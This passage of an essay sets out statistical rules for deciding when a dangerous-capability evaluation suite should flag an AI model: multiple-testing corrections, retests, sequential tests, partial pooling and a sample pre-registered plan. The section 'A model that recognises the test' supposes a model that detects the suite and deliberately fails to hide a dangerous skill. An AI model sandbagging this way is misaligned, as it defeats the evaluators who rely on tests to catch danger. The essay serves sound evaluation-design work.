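For each rule, the table gives the chance of flagging a harmless model and the chance of detecting each of two kinds of change. An alarm counts as a detection only if it comes from a task whose success rate has risen.

| Rule for flagging the model | Harmless model | One task at 30% | All 300 tasks at 7% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 or more successes in 20 on any task | 99% | 89% | Over 99.9% |
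| 7 or more in 20 on any task (Bonferroni) | 1% | 39% | 8% |
| 4 or more in 20, then 8 or more in 60 fresh attempts | 5% | 89% | 55% |
| 329 or more in all 6,000 attempts | 5% | 8% | Over 99.9% |

A harmless model reaches four successes on a given task 1.6% of the time, but across 300 tasks it does so 4.8 times on average. Bonferroni's correction limits the false alarm rate to 0.017% per task. A harmless model reaches six successes 0.033% of the time, so the threshold has to be seven, and a model usually falls short of that even on a task where it is dangerous. A more lenient correction, like those Vaccaro and colleagues recommend for uplift studies, could set the threshold at six. That would detect the danger on such a task 58% of the time and flag a harmless model on at least one of the 300 tasks 9% of the time.

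Retesting works as well here as it does in groundwater monitoring. With a harmless model, the developer would retest about five tasks, adding some 290 attempts to the original 6,000. Without retesting, the developer would need 40 attempts on every task, or 12,000 in all, to get the same detection rate with Bonferroni's correction.

The total number of successes across all tasks is nearly useless for finding one dangerous task. Such a task adds only five successes on average to an expected 300, while chance typically moves the total by about 17. A rise from 5% to 7% on every task adds 120 successes, which a test of the total will almost certainly detect, although testing each task with Bonferroni's correction usually misses it. The developer has to decide beforehand whether such a small, general improvement is dangerous.

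A developer can use both kinds of rule. Raising the threshold for the total to 350 cuts its false alarm rate to 0.2%, and the rule still detects the general rise more than 99.9% of the time. If three successes trigger a retest and ten successes in 60 attempts are needed to confirm the alarm, the chance of detecting one dangerous task rises to 96% and the false alarm rate falls to 1.7%. This version of the retest requires about 1,360 extra attempts instead of 290.

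### Starting from "dangerous"

The developer could instead assume that the model is dangerous until the results on every task show otherwise. The null hypothesis is then that the success rate is at least 30% on one or more tasks. As with the heart-rhythm tests, the developer can still test each task at an alpha of 5%.

| Attempts per task | Most successes allowed on any task | Total attempts | Chance of clearing a harmless model |
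|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 2 | 6,000 | Practically zero |
| 40 | 6 | 12,000 | 36% |
| 50 | 9 | 15,000 | 95% |
| 60 | 11 | 18,000 | 99% |

With 20 attempts per task, a harmless model passes each task 92% of the time, so it will almost certainly fail at least one of the 300. Tripling the attempts to 60 solves this because the results for rates of 5% and 30% then hardly overlap.

The improved retest gets nearly the same result with far fewer attempts. It misses a task with a true success rate of 30% about 4% of the time, mostly because the model succeeds fewer than three times in the first 20 attempts. The rule therefore keeps the chance of missing a dangerous task below 5%, as a test whose null hypothesis is "dangerous" must, and clears a harmless model 98% of the time with about 7,400 attempts. Once a plan limits both missed dangers and false alarms, the choice of null hypothesis matters much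 less.

None of these rules provides much information about rates between 5% and 30%. The improved retest would flag a task with a true rate of 15% about a quarter of the time. If 15% would already be dangerous, the developer has to design the test around that rate and run more attempts.

### Stopping as soon as the evidence is strong enough

In *When Can We Conclude a Dangerous Capability is Absent?*, Bukkapatnam and Karuturi treat the claim that a capability is absent as a one-sided test of whether the success rate is below a stated threshold. They conclude that several widely cited evaluations had too little statistical power to support the policy claims based on them. They also propose a sequential test that needs up to 40% fewer trials on average when the capability is absent.

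The method uses the *sequential probability ratio test*. After each attempt, the tester divides the probability of the results so far at a 30% success rate by their probability at a 5% success rate. Each success multiplies this ratio by 6, and each failure multiplies it by 0.74. Suppose the tester clears a task when the ratio falls to 1/20 and flags it when the ratio reaches 6,000. The chance of clearing a dangerous task is then at most 1 in 20. The chance of flagging a harmless task is at most 1 in 6,000, so the chance of flagging any harmless task among the 300 is at most 5%. Ten failures in a row would clear a task, and five successes in a row would flag it.

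A harmless model would need about 15 attempts per task, or 4,600 in total. The saving is much larger than 40% because the strict limit on false alarms makes a fixed-length test long but barely delays clearing a harmless task. Tasks with intermediate rates take longer, averaging about 50 attempts at a true rate of 15%.

Bukkapatnam and Karuturi also derive Bonferroni and Simes corrections for testing several capabilities at once. A developer who publishes a list of absent capabilities needs such a correction to keep the chance of any wrong entry to at most 5%. The developer doesn't need one to make a single claim that every tested capability is absent.

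Stopping rules can also be used to end testing once an estimate is precise enough. *Knowing When to Stop* (Pilditch, 2026) describes software from the UK's AI Security Institute that does this, for example by stopping when a 97% interval is less than five percentage points wide. In nine trial settings, each with about 200 questions asked ten times, it would have saved between 57% and 97% of the attempts while changing the scores by only 0.006 on average, on a scale from 0 to 1.

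That is a large saving when measuring an average, but it could be a mistake when the aim is to find one dangerous task. If a developer treated the invented suite as a single group, the estimate of its average would be precise enough after about 360 attempts, little more than one per task. Pilditch recommends defining groups by model and task and warns that larger groups may hide differences. The software is also more cautious when a model's estimated success rate is below 1%, where a rare success matters most, but a suite on which harmless models score 5% would not trigger that safeguard.

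### One harmful output against a clean record

In the invented suite, one success in 20 attempts is evidence that the task is harmless, because that result is about 55 times as likely at a success rate of 5% as at 30%. Three successes are about equally likely at either rate, and four are ten times as likely at 30% as at 5%.

People who say that one alarming result should be enough usually have something rarer in mind. In *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, Kaur (2026) calculates how much a single harmful output should change a tester's mind, and how much a clean record should. Kaur compares an unsafe model with an acceptable one that produces harmful outputs half as often. Both are tested on 520 prompts, the number in AdvBench, a public set of harmful requests. The figures below, converted from Kaur's, are the factors by which each result multiplies the odds that the model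 is unsafe.

| Harm rate of the unsafe model | No harmful outputs | Exactly one harmful output |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.07 | 0.15 |
| 0.5% | 0.27 | 0.54 |
| 0.1% | 0.77 | 1.54 |
| 0.01% | 0.97 | 1.95 |
| 0.001% | 0.997 | 1.99 |

A clean record is strong evidence against common harms but almost no evidence against rare ones. A model that produces a harmful output once in 1,000 prompts has a 59% chance of producing none across all 520. Reducing that chance to 5% would take about 3,000 prompts, or about 30,000 for a harm ten times rarer.

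Kaur correctly puts the crossover at a harm rate of 0.13%, above which the clean record is stronger evidence than the single harmful output. Above about 0.27%, one harmful output also favours the acceptable model, because the unsafe one would be expected to produce more. It is easy to misread the result in that range as a clean record outweighing a failure, when both favour the same model.

For very rare harms, a single harmful output at most doubles the odds that the model is unacceptable, because an acceptable model can produce the same output half as often. That seems too little for something alarming. One verified case is much stronger evidence that the model can produce the output at all. This evidence multiplies the odds by the chance of such a finding if the model is capable, divided by the chance of a mistaken finding if it is not. If those chances are 10% and 0.1%, the odds rise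 a hundredfold.

A developer could therefore reserve an any-signal rule for tasks that a harmless model should never complete, such as producing a working attack on a well-defended system. Even then, the rule would flag more harmless models as the number of attempts grows. If grading wrongly records a success once in 20,000 attempts, the rule would flag 26% of harmless models over 6,000 attempts, but only 1% over ten tasks with 20 attempts each.

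Kaur also shows that a harder attack on a model is not always a better test. Suppose a team of testers can get harmful output from 90% of unsafe models and 10% of acceptable ones. If the team fails, the odds that the model is unsafe fall by a factor of nine. If a harder attack still works on 90% of unsafe models but also on 85% of acceptable ones, failure reduces the odds by only a third. An expert who sends 100 prompts, adapting each to the previous answer, has run one trial rather than 100.

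### Tasks that differ and tasks that share a skill

Some tasks are easier than others for a harmless model. Suppose its success rate still averages 5%, but with a standard deviation of 3.4 percentage points between tasks. Bonferroni's threshold of seven successes would then flag a harmless model about 35% of the time instead of 1%. The correction still works as intended, but the null hypothesis of exactly 5% on every task is false.

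Retesting makes this worse, because 60 fresh attempts are enough to show that an easy task really is easier than average. By a rough calculation, the improved retest would confirm about four tasks on a harmless model. A developer can instead set a baseline for each task from earlier models that proved harmless in use, much as the EPA compares a well with its own history.

A dangerous skill can be easier to detect when several tasks depend on it. If one skill raises ten tasks to 30%, Bonferroni's correction flags at least one of them 99% of the time, compared with 39% when the skill raises only one task. If a weaker skill raises the ten tasks only to 12%, Bonferroni's correction would flag at least one about 6% of the time, and the improved retest would do so 55% of the time. A threshold of 350 for the overall total would detect the weaker skill about 2% of the time.

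The developer can detect the weaker skill by adding up successes within each group of related tasks. If it sorts the 300 tasks into 30 groups of ten and flags any group with at least 22 successes in 200 attempts, it detects the skill 70% of the time. A harmless model triggers a flag only 1.4% of the time. The developer has to choose the groups before seeing the scores.

Correlated mistakes are harder to deal with. If a faulty automatic grader accepts useless answers across a group of tasks, the retest will repeat the error, just as a second measurement from the same bottle of water can reproduce a problem with the sample. A person should therefore read some of the successful attempts before treating an alarm as confirmed.

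### Partial pooling

Gelman, Hill and Yajima (2009), in *Why we (usually) don't have to worry about multiple comparisons*, argue that a suitable statistical model can replace corrections. They object to assuming that effects are exactly zero, which they consider rarely true in social science. They worry more about getting the direction of an effect wrong or badly misjudging its size.

Their alternative is a *multilevel model*, which treats the separate effects as draws from a common distribution and estimates how widely they vary. It then moves each estimate towards the average, which is called *partial pooling*. In the simplest version, where every group has the same sampling error, the difference between two groups shrinks by the factor

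σ_θ² / (σ_θ² + σ_y²)

where σ_θ is the standard deviation of the true effects and σ_y is the sampling error in each group's estimate. If the true effects hardly vary, the model attributes most of the observed differences to chance and shrinks them heavily. The uncertainty shrinks too, but more slowly, so fewer differences count as significant.

Gelman and colleagues tested this with simulations based on a study of exam coaching in eight schools. When the true effects varied little, conventional comparisons produced at least one significant difference between schools in 47% of simulations, and only 63% of the significant differences had the right direction. The multilevel model, with no formal correction for the 28 comparisons, produced at least one significant difference in 5% of simulations, and 89% of its significant differences had the right direction.

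Tests of AI models suit this approach in some ways, because attempts are nested within tasks and tasks within skills. The UK's AI Security Institute has published a multilevel method for these tests and says that conventional analysis can overestimate or underestimate what models can do. Hong and colleagues used a multilevel model in their laboratory trial and also allowed for differences in skill between participants.

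But the same pooling that prevents false alarms can hide an isolated danger. Suppose a multilevel model has learned from many harmless tasks that rates average 5%, with the standard deviation of 3.4 points used above. For a task with k successes in n attempts, its estimate is

(k + 2) / (n + 40)

The model in effect adds 40 earlier attempts, two of them successful, to every task's record. A task with seven successes in 20 attempts has a raw rate of 35%, but its estimated rate is only 15%, and under the model the chance that its true rate is 30% or more is 0.3%. Even if 18 of 60 fresh attempts then succeed, the estimate rises only to 22.5%.

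Suppose the developer instead assumes that 299 tasks in 300 have a rate of 5% and one has a rate of 30%. The same seven successes then give a 95% chance that this is the dangerous task. The conclusion differs only because the new assumption allows for a rare exception.

Gelman and colleagues recognise that their method works best when the effects are *exchangeable*, meaning that nobody has reason beforehand to expect one to be larger than another. They say that outcomes from very different areas take more work to model, and they would not treat 120 combinations of outcome, treatment, sex and race as exchangeable. A developer can reasonably use a multilevel model to set baselines and estimate the average for each skill, but should not let the model cancel a confirmed alarm on one task unless tests on simulated data have shown that it can detect an isolated danger.

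### A model that recognises the test

These calculations assume that the model tries to complete the tasks. If a dangerous model has a 20% chance of recognising the suite and deliberately failing, the chance of missing one dangerous task rises from 4% to 23%. Running more attempts would not reduce this added risk, because a model that recognised the suite would fail every attempt.

A positive control, like the one in heart-rhythm studies, is a partial check. The developer runs the same tests on a model known to have the dangerous skill, perhaps one it trained for the purpose, to see how often the tests detect it. But Kaur points out that this will overstate how often the tests would detect the skill in the new model if the new model changes its behavior when it suspects a test and the control model doesn't.

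*What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) argues that evaluations cannot establish upper bounds on capabilities. A model with a success rate below 30% under one set of prompts and tools could have a higher rate under better ones. The suite can still support a narrower claim about what the model did with a stated amount of help. Extending that claim to tasks outside the suite requires an assumption about how tasks are related. Wu, Sima and Szpankowski have begun to treat this problem mathematically in *Certifying Capabilities from Finite Tests*.

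### What current guidance covers

Official guidance on AI testing is less specific than its medical counterpart. *Best Practice* (2026) comes from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, whose ten members include the United States and the European Union. It advises evaluators to define what they are measuring beforehand, consider statistical power and record every change to prompts or scoring. But interpreting results is outside its scope, so it does not tell a developer how to turn 300 results into one decision.

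According to the document, the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI requires evaluations to show internal validity, external validity and reproducibility. These are requirements for sound measurement, so a developer could meet them on all 300 tasks and still flag almost every harmless model by acting on any task with four successes.

In January 2026, the US standards agency NIST announced a draft of voluntary practices for automated benchmarks in *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*. The draft has a section on analysing and reporting results, but the announcement does not mention multiple testing.

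In *PREP-Eval*, Carro, Burnell and colleagues offer a procedure that could include a decision rule. Evaluators set their goals, design the tests, write a plan and register it before running the tests. They can revise the plan later, but must record and justify each departure from it. Carro and colleagues compare the incentives of AI developers with those of drug companies, and complain that recent system cards contain very little about why developers chose particular tests or whether they ran others.

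### The plan

A plan for the invented suite could fit on one page. It assumes the developer has already replaced or recalibrated any task on which harmless models score well above 5%.

| Item | What the developer writes down |
|---|---|
| Task hierarchy | 300 tasks in 30 named skill groups, plus ten separate tasks on which one verified success is enough. Any other task is exploratory and cannot raise or cancel an alarm. |
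| Null hypothesis | The model is harmless, with a 5% success rate on each of the 300 tasks. "Dangerous" means 30% or more on at least one. |
| Tolerated errors | At most a 5% chance of flagging a harmless model, and at most a 5% chance of clearing one with a task at 30%. |
| Trials | 20 attempts per task. The plan defines an attempt, including its time limit and computing budget. |
| Elicitation effort | The same tools and the same number of hours spent improving prompts for each model, checked on a positive control. |
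| Retests | Three successes on a task lead to 60 fresh attempts. Ten successes in those 60 confirm the alarm. |
| Totals | 22 successes in a group's first 200 attempts, or 350 in the suite's first 6,000, also raise an alarm. |
| Interim safeguards | No release before the retests finish. After an alarm, only approved testers have access until a named group reports. |
| Permitted changes | Repairs to broken tasks, decided by people who have not seen the model's scores. New thresholds apply from the next model. |

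The parts of this rule have false alarm rates of 1.7% for the retested tasks, 1.4% for the groups, 0.2% for the overall total and 1% for the ten separate tasks. These add up to 4.3%, so the false alarm rate of the whole rule stays below 5% even if the parts are correlated.

Unlike the alirocumab trial, the plan doesn't use a fixed testing order, because evaluators would then have to ignore an alarm in a later group of tasks whenever an earlier group looked safe.

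The definition of an attempt needs as much care as the thresholds. If the developer began counting the best of five tries as one attempt, a harmless model's success rate would rise from 5% to 23%, close to the 30% meant to indicate danger. Switching from five tries to one could hide a real skill. In an example from Kaur, Anthropic reported that its Claude 2 model gave a response worse than a standard refusal on four of 328 prompts, but it had sampled five responses to each prompt. Readers could calculate the share of prompts that produced a bad response, but not the share of responses that were bad.

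Interim safeguards should begin after a confirmed alarm, not after the first high score. A harmless model will have three or more successes on about 23 tasks, so restrictions triggered by a first high score would apply to every model. The automatic retests are quick enough to finish before release. Restrictions after a confirmed alarm would affect few harmless models and would protect people during the slower investigation of what the model can do.

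Developers will object that a fixed rule stops experts from using what they know. The plan can let experts overrule an alarm, but the stated error rates then no longer hold. If experts wrongly dismiss one in ten alarms on dangerous tasks, the chance of missing a single dangerous task rises from 4% to 14%. The plan could limit such mistakes by specifying what evidence justifies overruling an alarm, such as a transcript showing that the grader accepted a wrong answer. The same experts should check a sample of the tasks that raised no alarm, since a grader can also reject right answers.

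The error rates a developer tolerates should depend on how harmful each error would be. Kaur uses two numbers to calculate how much evidence is needed: the odds before testing that the model is unsafe, and the harm of releasing an unsafe model relative to the harm of a needless delay. If the odds are even and the release would be 100 times as harmful, the test has to reduce the odds to 1 in 100. For a model with one dangerous task, a clean result on the 300 tasks reduces them only to about 1 in 24, so the developer would need more attempts or other evidence. If only 1 in 20 such models were unsafe before testing, the same clean result would be enough.

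The baseline will also go out of date. If ordinary progress raises harmless models to 7% on every task, the overall total will flag nearly all of them. The developer can then raise the threshold, but it should still apply the old one to the model that exposed the problem and complete the investigation the plan requires. It should report the next model's results under both thresholds.
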